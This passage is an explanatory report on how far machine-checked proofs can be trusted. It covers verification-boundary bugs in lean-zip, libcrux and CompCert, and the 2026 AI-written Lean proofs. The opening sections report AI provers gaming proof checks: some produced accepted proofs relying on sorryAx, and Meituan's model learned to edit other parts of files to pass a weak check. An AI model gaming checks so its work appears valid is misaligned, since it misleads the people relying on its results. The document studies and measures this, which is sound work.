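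Two later studies measured how often such proofs occur. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) had three AI provers attempt problems from four benchmarks. Their system first accepted any proof that compiled and passed an automatic scan for `sorry`. They then listed the axioms each accepted proof depended on. Only DeepSeek's small model produced accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and all of them were for PutnamBench problems.

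The other study, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers noticed that their model's success rate jumped after about 80 steps of training. They had checked only that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, and the model had learned to cheat by editing other parts of the file. They wrote a stricter check that inspects the structure of the code, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the cheating model with the retrained one on 1,024 training problems.

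| Prover and setting | Passed the weaker check | Also passed the stricter check | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's small model, 32 attempts per problem | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| The same, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| The same, 32 attempts guided by a search method | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| The same, 128 guided attempts | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 128 guided attempts | 36 | 36 | 0% |
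| LongCat-Flash-Prover, cheating version | 999 | 286 | 71% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, retrained version | 702 | 499 | 29% |

The first five rows are for PutnamBench and use the axiom list as the stricter check. The last two use Meituan's own check, which may miss some kinds of cheating or reject some valid proofs, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

The retrained Meituan model had a lower apparent success rate than the cheating one but produced many more valid proofs, so cheating had evidently replaced real proving. Even after retraining, more than a quarter of the proofs that passed the weaker check failed the stricter one.

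The share of invalid proofs also depends on how hard the problems are. With the same limit of 128 attempts, DeepSeek's small model solved about 190 of the 244 problems in an easier benchmark that Vamshi and Yang used. Eight invalid proofs would have made up about 4% of its successes there, compared with 44% on PutnamBench. Careful checking therefore matters most when a prover seems to succeed on problems that it would normally fail.

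Breitner said in December 2026 that he had seen no unprompted attempt by an AI agent to exploit Lean, and that the apparent exceptions he knew of were publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Taken literally, his remark is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek case, but he was discussing attacks on the kernel, while DeepSeek's and Meituan's models got past weak checks around it. One developer's experience also can't show how often such attempts happen, especially inside AI companies.

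The manual's advice about when to use comparator is not entirely consistent. It recommends the tool whenever a proof may be malicious, which by its own definition includes every unreviewed AI proof, but it also says such protection should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards. The measured rejection rates support the broader recommendation, at least for proofs that someone intends to rely on. Listing the axioms catches the errors in the DeepSeek case, but a model that can edit the rest of the file might change what the theorem means, which comparator is designed to detect.

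Some services already run comparator on every proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses it to verify submissions automatically. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research service that returns an AI-written proof only after comparator accepts it. In the paper's tests, the service proved 1,896 of 2,012 benchmark entries for an average of about 15 cents each at the AI model's list prices, so strict checking is compatible with cheap, large-scale proving. The service rechecks proofs with Lean's official kernel, but a user who suspects a deliberate attack still has reason to run the other kernels.

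## Where the proof ends in verified software

A proof about a program covers the code named in the theorem, but a running program always includes other code. The verification boundary separates the two, and anyone who ships verified code relies on the code on both sides.

### The layers around a verified core

| Layer | What it does | How a fault there can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Lets other programs call the verified code conveniently | It discards an error that the verified code reported |
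| Foreign code | Supplies parts written in another language or for one type of processor | It returns a wrong answer that the proof assumed was right |
| Translator and compiler | Turn the source code into a form the prover can read, and into machine code | The program that runs differs from the program in the proof |
| Runtime | Manages memory and files while the program runs | It corrupts data that the verified code handles correctly |
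| Hardware model | Tells the prover what each processor instruction does | The real processor does something else |
| Callers | Use the verified code from outside | They break a condition that the proof took for granted |

Compiler faults are a known problem for verified code. Firefox includes verified cryptographic code in its source. A comment in that code's folder, listed by the code index Searchfox, warns that GCC compiler versions before 5.5 incorrectly optimise certain processor-specific operations.

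One way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove properties of the machine code itself. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, does this for open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that OSS-Verify compiles each library, together with a small test program that calls it, for RISC-V processors. An AI agent then proves in Rocq that the result doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB. Developers applied OSS-Verify to 239 test programs from 123 libraries, and it exposed hundreds of bugs. But someone who compiles the same library for an Intel processor runs different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover.

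The proof also covers only the calls that the test program makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. Each read should copy no more than the amount of data left, but the code uses the total size as the limit. If the data are 64 bytes long and a caller asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The test program reads only once, when the amount left equals the total, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

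Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make any legal sequence of calls, and have written them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. The researchers have published them as open challenges.

### Early tests of verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. They used it to find more than 325 compiler bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved in Coq that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

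Csmith exposed errors in CompCert's unverified front end. It also showed that the hardware model omitted a 16-bit limit on certain numbers in PowerPC instructions, so CompCert could produce instructions that the assembler rejected. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, though they had found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies the models of C and of the target processors as places where errors could still lead to wrong code.

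*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several servers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other outside components, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols themselves. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The researchers then built a testing tool aimed at the boundaries of the verified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

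AI systems can now write much more verified code, but problems still arise at the limits of what has been proved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) summarises an earlier project by Philipp, in which an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software. The verifier proved 49,280 separate claims about this code but still missed several critical defects.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

The Lean version of zlib described at the start of this reference is called lean-zip, and the size limit in its theorem is one gigabyte. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when the blogger had a Claude agent attack the program in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

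The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tested the program 105,823,818 times. It found two faults.

One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The header of a ZIP file records how much compressed data follows. Lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

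The other fault was in Lean's runtime, and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims that n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

n + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them. Any Lean program that reads a file could have this problem if an attacker can choose the read size. A fix was awaiting approval when the blogger published the post.

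The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is good evidence that the code is robust, but little of that robustness comes from the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors even in code that nobody has proved anything about. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

### What Cryspen claimed for libcrux

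The most detailed public argument about a verification boundary concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen. The messaging app Signal uses some of libcrux's code. Two of the library's algorithms are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

Part of libcrux comes from HACL*, an older library that researchers verified in the language F*. Cryspen writes the newer algorithms directly in Rust and uses its tool hax to translate them into F*, where people and automatic solvers prove them correct.

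Cryspen's claims about how much it had verified varied between sources. A copy of libcrux contains an older README, the introductory page that comes with the code, headed "the formally verified crypto library". In slides from a conference talk, Cryspen (2025) described "full formal verification" of 16,000 lines of Rust. On a documentation page, it called the libcrux version of ML-KEM formally verified, without qualification.

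Other pages were more careful, and a reader who went past the headline could have learned about some of the limits. The old README already had badges for parts that were mostly unverified, and warned that the interfaces to HACL* code might not be verified. The README for Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) limited the claim to the portable code and the version for Intel processors with AVX2, instructions that process several numbers at once. It mentioned a version for ARM processors, which most phones use, but did not list it as verified.

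### Kobeissi's thirteen bugs

Nadim Kobeissi runs audits at Symbolic Software, another company that sells cryptographic expertise. His paper *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen bugs, eleven of them new, in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related Cryspen library for encrypting messages. He places nine in unverified code and four inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs.

| Bug | Kobeissi's placement | Effect |
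|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs to a substitute for missing ARM instructions | Outside | Wrong keys and signatures on some computers |
| Inconsistent byte order between processor versions | Outside | Decryption failures in Signal |
| Missing check for a shared secret of zero | Outside | An attacker can make encryption keys predictable |
| Message counter too small | Outside | Reuse of a number that must be unique, which can expose messages |
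| No rule for choosing between two equivalent signatures | Outside | Anyone can turn one valid signature into another |
| Unnecessary step in generating signing keys | Outside | Keys drawn from 2²⁵¹ possibilities instead of 2²⁵⁶ |
| Decryption error ignored by a wrapper | Outside | One malformed message crashes the program |
| Size limit in ML-DSA set too high | Outside | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
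| ML-DSA check applied to the wrong count | Outside | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
| Wrong constant for decompression in ML-KEM | Inside | Specification disagrees with the standard |
| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM encryption | Inside | Specification disagrees with the standard |
| Lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Inside | False statement in a proof |
| Multiplication defined as x × x instead of x × y | Inside | Wrong definition beneath the proofs for Intel processors |

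The bugs outside the boundary vary greatly in importance. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) acknowledges that the slightly smaller set of signing keys is still far too large to search. The message counter bug matters more, but only to heavy users. The counter returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages in one session, which would take roughly 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. A debug build, which developers use for testing, would stop at that point, but the release builds people normally run would continue and reuse the numbers.

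The ignored decryption error shows how a wrapper can undo the benefit of a proof. The verified code correctly reported that a message was malformed, but the wrapper crashed whenever it received such a report. A developer had written the proper response on the next line and disabled it.

The error in the ML-DSA size limit was an ordinary coding mistake. A signature contains a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA each must be below 130,994 in absolute value. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) found that the code that checks signatures used 262,066 as the limit. The format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The code that creates signatures used the right limit. Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the module containing the check without a proof. Cryspen fixed both ML-DSA checks on 4 March.

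### The four bugs inside the boundary

The decompression bug is easiest to see with numbers. ML-KEM shrinks some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The F* specification adds 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. With d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 instead of 0. Someone evidently copied 1664 from the formula for compression, where it is correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* slightly overstates the error. It lists five values of d and says the specification's formula and the correct one disagree on every input for each. That is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

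The missing conversion step is a larger mistake. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form, similar to a Fourier transform, and must convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The specification adds the two forms directly, which gives a meaningless result.

In both cases, the Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong, so trying to prove that the code met the specification would have failed and revealed the mistake. But the build settings accepted the relevant module without proof. Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, but that can't be right when the code and the definition disagree.

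Skipped proofs also explain the false lemma about 12-bit numbers. Cryspen's build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that turned them back on. Yet the project's status table listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file described it as only loosely checked.

The multiplication bug is in a file that describes Intel's AVX2 instructions to F*. The definition multiplies x by itself, which contradicts the axioms about how multiplication behaves. A contradiction can in principle prove anything, but F* hides the definition from the solver and gives it only the axioms, so the solver can't use the contradiction. According to a post by Symbolic Software, the axioms describe the multiplication that Intel processors actually perform. The post therefore goes too far when it concludes that the proofs would accept the code whether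 or not it was correct. The danger is that a later proof might reveal the definition and then prove something false.

### Coverage and the comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi also estimated how much of the ML-KEM code has proofs that someone checks. His figure was 58.4%, and zero for the ARM version, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports him. The ARM figure agrees with Cryspen's README, which never listed the ARM code as verified. The 58.4% figure depends on what counts as deployed code, and someone who uses only the ARM version gets much less coverage.

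Proofs often leave out the fast versions of the code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for existing cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, for about $467. The paper states that these proofs cover the portable version but not the faster ones that process several numbers at once.

Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same kinds of failure in both. He attributes the difference between the projects to how they manage those failures. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarises his paper, Amazon says it has verified only portions of its library. The company reruns the proofs whenever the code changes and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on each platform.

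The paper also gives an audit method that requires no expertise in proving theorems. An auditor looks for annotations and build settings that exclude code from proof, compares the specifications with the published standards, confirms that the proofs run, and then checks the project's public claims against what the build does. The method would have flagged the status table for the 12-bit lemma, because the table contradicted the build settings.

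### Cryspen's reply and its new documentation

Cryspen replied on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi's first post, with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped create both HACL* and libcrux, wrote that verified libraries can still have bugs. He said that over the past decade these had repeatedly appeared in unverified parts, and that none had been found in the verified code so far. He acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux, including the faulty ARM substitute, which he had written himself. He did not mention hpke-rs, which had the message counter problem and the missing zero check.

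Symbolic Software responded by publishing the three ML-KEM bugs in the lower part of the table and, a few days later, the multiplication bug. Symbolic Software says Cryspen had also blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Later posts brought Symbolic Software's total to sixteen bugs. Its *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five in code for secure internet connections and small devices. In June, according to *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to a new company, so Kobeissi criticises "CE Labs" in later versions of the work.

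Bhargavan also announced that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week. The current README for libcrux differs from the old one in several ways:

| | Older README | Current README |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "the formally verified crypto library" | "a high-assurance cryptographic library in Rust" |
| What is verified | The library, with exceptions given further down | Code from HACL*, and Rust code checked with hax |
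| Meaning of "verified" | Not explained | Lists properties such as memory safety and agreement with a mathematical specification |
| Readiness | Not discussed | Says that libcrux is in pre-release and asks production users to contact the maintainers |
| Secrets leaking through running time | Not discussed | Says that compiled programs are not verified against this |

The warning about running time concerns the compiler. Even if programmers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, a compiler may rearrange it so that the time depends on the key. The new README is clearly more accurate, though a part can still get the highest badge when "most (or all)" of its code qualifies. Readers have to open the notes for that part to learn which modules the badge doesn't cover.

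### What remains disputed

Cryspen and Kobeissi disagree about whether anyone has found a bug in verified code, and the answer depends on which code counts as verified. Cryspen's status table listed some modules as verified although the build skipped their proofs. By that standard, Kobeissi found mistakes in verified code. If code counts as verified only when its proofs have been run, the three ML-KEM mistakes survived because the relevant code was unverified. None of the four mistakes made the running code wrong. Kobeissi therefore has the better argument about Cryspen's documentation, but he has not shown that faulty code passed a proof that F* checked.

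Cryspen and Symbolic Software also contradict each other about how often the proofs run. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified. Symbolic Software named the setting that skips slow proofs and reported that nothing in the project ever switches it off. Symbolic Software's account is more specific, and anyone could have checked it against the public code at the time. Cryspen does not seem to have published a detailed answer.

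The argument was partly about whether the bugs deserved public security warnings. RustSec, which maintains the warnings that Rust developers' tools check automatically, closed Kobeissi's submissions. According to flyingpenguin, Cryspen submitted its own warnings in late March with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, and RustSec accepted them. That supports his view of the bugs' importance but does not settle either side's complaints about the other's conduct.

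### Translating Rust for the prover

In April, Kobeissi examined hax, which translates Rust into F*. A proof in F* applies to the Rust program only if the translation is faithful, and nobody has proved that it is. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five short programs that expose gaps in the translation. They are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux. F* fully accepted three of them.

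One of these three contains a false assumption. A line of Rust sets a bit of a secret key to 1 when it should be 0, and the next line uses hax's `assume!` to state that the bit is 0. `assume!` does nothing when the program runs, but F* treats the statement as an axiom. The contradiction then lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function. As with `assume` statements in other verifiers, this happens only if a developer writes the false assumption, so a search for `assume!` would find the risk.

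Another gap involves integer overflow. In the F* version, the program stops on overflow, as a debug build would, but a release build continues with a wrong number. The proof still holds for callers that respect the function's stated limits, but a caller that violates them gets a silent error that the F* version does not represent. The small message counter in hpke-rs had the same difference between builds.

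The last of the three concerns rotation, which shifts the bits of a number round in a circle. F* has a declaration of the operation but no definition of what it does. Symbolic Software says that a cipher that rotated by 15 places instead of 16 would also verify. That is true if the proof only has to show that the program never crashes. If the specification calls for a rotation by 16, the proof would fail, because F* could not prove that rotating by 15 gives the same answer.

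The other two programs contain loops that hax translates into a form F* can prove nothing useful about. F* did not fully accept either program, but Symbolic Software says projects commonly skip the proofs for such modules. Symbolic Software described a one-line fix for the main cause and recommended a different translation method, used by the tool Aeneas, for some of the deeper gaps. Cryspen has since released a version of hax that can translate Rust into Lean through Aeneas, and has used it to verify an implementation of the hash function SHA-3.

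### Why the counts are not failure rates

| Case | Faults outside the verified code | Faults in specifications or proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 13, including 2 in verification tools | 3 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 2 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 9 | 4, by Kobeissi's placement |

Altogether, 24 of these 31 faults (77%) were outside the verified code. The counts don't account for how much code was on each side, how hard people searched it for faults or how often they used it, so they aren't evidence that verified code causes 23% of failures, or that a verified library fails at any particular rate.

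The effect of searching can be large. The number of bugs found in some code is

bugs found = lines of code × bugs per line × share of bugs found

Suppose a library has 20,000 lines inside the proof boundary and 5,000 outside, with one bug per 1,000 lines in both parts, which makes 20 bugs inside and five outside. If reviewers find 10% of the bugs inside and 80% of those outside, they report two inside and four outside. Most of the reported bugs are then outside the boundary, although most of the actual bugs are inside it. Kobeissi and Fonseca's team both had reasons to look closely at the boundary, where earlier work had found faults.

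A bug's effect also depends on who uses the code. The fault in libcrux's ARM substitute produced wrong signatures on some computers and never ran on others. A wrong specification may affect nobody until a developer changes the code to match it.

HACL* gives better evidence that the edges are riskier, because Bhargavan reports the size of each part. Over nine years, its developers twice had to change verified code because they found errors in the specifications. Users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms. The verified F* source has 245,000 lines, so even three bugs in the connecting code would be about 200 times as many per line as the two specification errors. People may have tested the connecting code more thoroughly, but that would explain the gap only if they had found a far larger share of its bugs.

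## How mathematicians decide to accept a machine-checked proof

Mathematicians seldom check the proofs of theorems they cite or build on. They usually assume that other people have read those proofs. Nobody has read 17 million lines of Lean, and people began arguing about whether to believe such a proof decades before one existed.

### The arguments of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise it, a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Formal verifications of programs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody does this with them. De Millo and his colleagues concluded that verification could not create confidence in programs the way proof does in mathematics.

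The conclusion follows only if people find errors mainly by reading proofs. Pollack replied that many people can run their own checkers on a proof that none of them reads. The C compiler CompCert gives some evidence from software. Its users don't read its machine-checked proof, yet the Csmith tests found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages.

Kallel and El Louadi defend a narrower version of the 1979 argument. They accept that mechanical checking works, but say that readers make a result trustworthy, so an unreadable proof is not trustworthy on its own. If they are right, mathematicians should hesitate to accept a theorem whose proof nobody has read.

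In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, about physical machines. A proof that a program adds 2 and 2 and stores 4 assumes that the processor's "add" instruction behaves as the hardware model describes. No proof can establish that a particular chip behaves this way, because a proof relates formal objects to one another and a chip is a physical object.

Fetzer's point that verification cannot make a running program certain to work still holds. But a proof can rule out errors in the program's logic, and people can test the hardware model separately. Ordinary testing found that CompCert's model of PowerPC processors was missing a 16-bit limit, the kind of gap Fetzer described.

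### A proof that referees could not certify

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer calculations. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and reportedly ended up "99% certain" that the proof was correct. They could not check all the calculations, and the journal published the main paper in 2005 with a caveat to that effect.

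In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to write the whole proof formally. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014 and published the result in 2017. The referees had run into calculations that a proof assistant could check but people can't check by reading. They had not lacked time or interest, as the 1979 argument might suggest.

People still had to judge what Flyspeck had proved, and Scharf's later point about the constant in the density bound shows that they had not quite finished doing so.

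Hales now says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, a formal check serves much of the purpose of a proof. He also addresses mathematicians who learned to reason with sets and may distrust Lean's type theory. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some inaccessible cardinals added. The translations concern only the logic, so they don't protect against software errors such as the kernel bugs of 2026.

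### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a formalization might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

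Published counts of how many results came with Lean code differ widely. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, say in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that Lean had verified 162 of the papers. The table shows what each figure would mean as a count of papers and as a count of problems.

| Source | Figure given | Out of 722 papers | Out of 372 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
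| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | 42% with a complete Lean certificate | 303 | 156 |
| DeMillo and Lipton | 162 verified in Lean | 22% | 44% |
| Xena, 12 November | About 45% of papers with some Lean code | 325 | Not applicable |
| Xena, 12 November | 290 theorems with Lean code | 40% | 78% |

The first two figures nearly agree if both count problems, so DeMillo and Lipton probably wrote "papers" instead of "problems" by mistake. The figures on the Xena blog are higher partly because Kevin Buzzard counted any Lean code, including code for intermediate results only. They are also a month later than the first figure, and OpenAI had promised more formalizations over time in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Buzzard's two figures can both be right if some theorems appear in more than one paper.

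About 252 main theorems have a formal statement and an accompanying proof, after excluding the 38 or so cases where the code does not state the main theorem. This is the most useful number for someone deciding whether to rely on a paper.

OpenAI had withdrawn three papers by 10 October and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). Buzzard also attributes all three retractions to a sign error. If the papers shared one mistake, they count as one case, which would lack Lean code about 55% of the time.

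### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wrote his post for people who had heard that a theorem must be right because Lean had checked it, and for people who had heard that Lean's bugs made such checks worthless. He asks four questions about any Lean project, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
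4. Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel?

Compiling the code can be an obstacle: Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat code. Checking what the code proves is separate from checking the statement, because code elsewhere in a project could change what the statement means. As Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Buzzard recommends comparator for checking what the code proves, and its `--paranoid` option for kernel bugs.

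As of mid-November, nobody had systematically answered these questions for many of OpenAI's results. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail, and anyone could have run them. But a reader who cited one of these theorems as "checked in Lean" at that time was claiming more than anyone had confirmed.

Kallel and El Louadi explain such backlogs by comparing how many results a company can produce with how many experts can audit. A company that spends a budget B on results costing g each produces B/g of them. If the experts in a field have H hours to spare and each audit takes a hours, they can audit H/a results. As g falls, B/g rises but H/a stays the same. The model is useful, but it treats all results alike, whereas mathematicians choose what to read. They turned quickly to the release's quasi-Riemann theorem, which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above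 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October, 13 days after the release, that human experts had already unpacked the proof.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He had worked with the company's AI system, Claude, and said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

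Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT and the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, began checking the proof the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records when each check finished.

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel rechecking every compiled file | Accepted all |
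| 19:05 | Nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| 21:19 | Con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted, after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Con-leche comparing the theorems with trusted statements | All five theorems matched |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean on every compiled file | Accepted all, after Sutherland raised a step limit for five |
| 22:05 | Lean's kernel on the exported proof, and comparator | Still running |

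The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one type that it uses. A newer version of con-leche did support that type, so a log should record versions as well as verdicts.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose AI had helped write the proof. This would be a serious weakness if everyone had relied on his report alone, but he published the logs, the exported proof and a fingerprint of each file so that others could compare their results with his. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and produced the same export. They announced their "full confidence" in the proof at 13:55 on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's first check finished. In the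 same statement, they answered each of Buzzard's questions favourably.

The statement of the main theorem came from Mathlib, so nobody had to study a new definition to check what it meant. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then s has real part ½.

The formal statement excludes s = 1 as a result of earlier scrutiny. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a Lean function must return something there. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if Lean returned 0, an early version of the statement would be false for a trivial reason. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that Lean's value there is about −0.98, but the current version excludes the point anyway. Their journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described Mathlib's formal statement sixteen months before anyone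 proved it.

The same release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge's release supplied these statements itself. Small details in them matter. The simplest such function adds up 1/nˢ over odd n only, and

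L(s) = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s)

The first factor is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points, all with real part 0. The hypothesis is therefore true only if its formal statement excludes these points, as the release does with a strict inequality. Writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made the theorem unprovable, but Lean would still have accepted a proof under a condition that excluded too many points. The joint certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself, so anyone who cites the wider theorem should look for a separate expert reading of its statement.

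### How quickly opinion settled

According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected on the first day that the proof would stand. Faisal (2026) reported in *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* that Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at "approximately zero". By 24 November, Williams (2026) was using the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nielsen objected to one trivial condition, questioning what the code proved, and Schiller's rebuild answered the objection.

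On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same generalised hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians accepted the machine-checked proof instead, even though Masullo's was the one they could read.

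This is strong evidence against the idea that mathematicians will trust a result only if people have read its proof. But acceptance still had a social side. Experts had spent years discussing Mathlib's definitions, volunteers had written the checkers, and dozens of people lent their computers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. The speed of acceptance may also have depended on who Alpöge was and how famous the problem is. The kernel would have accepted the same files from an unknown author, but they might have received less attention.

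### The 2026 restatement

DeMillo and Lipton regard OpenAI's release as confirmation of their 1979 argument. They call the release industrial pollution of mathematics, because writing proofs now takes almost no effort while human attention remains scarce. In their paper, they attack formal proof on specification, trust in the checker, and usefulness.

On specification, DeMillo and Lipton rightly conclude that a proof is only as good as its definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where the letters count corners, edges and faces. Euler's proof seemed sound, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded such shapes. The example also shows an advantage of formal proof, since a Lean author has to define "solid", which Euler could leave vague. If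 the definition allowed picture frames, the theorem would be false and Lean's kernel would reject the proof.

The paper also predicts that for truly interesting theorems this refining of definitions will never end, and provers will always report failure. The formal proofs of the four color theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem are clear counterexamples.

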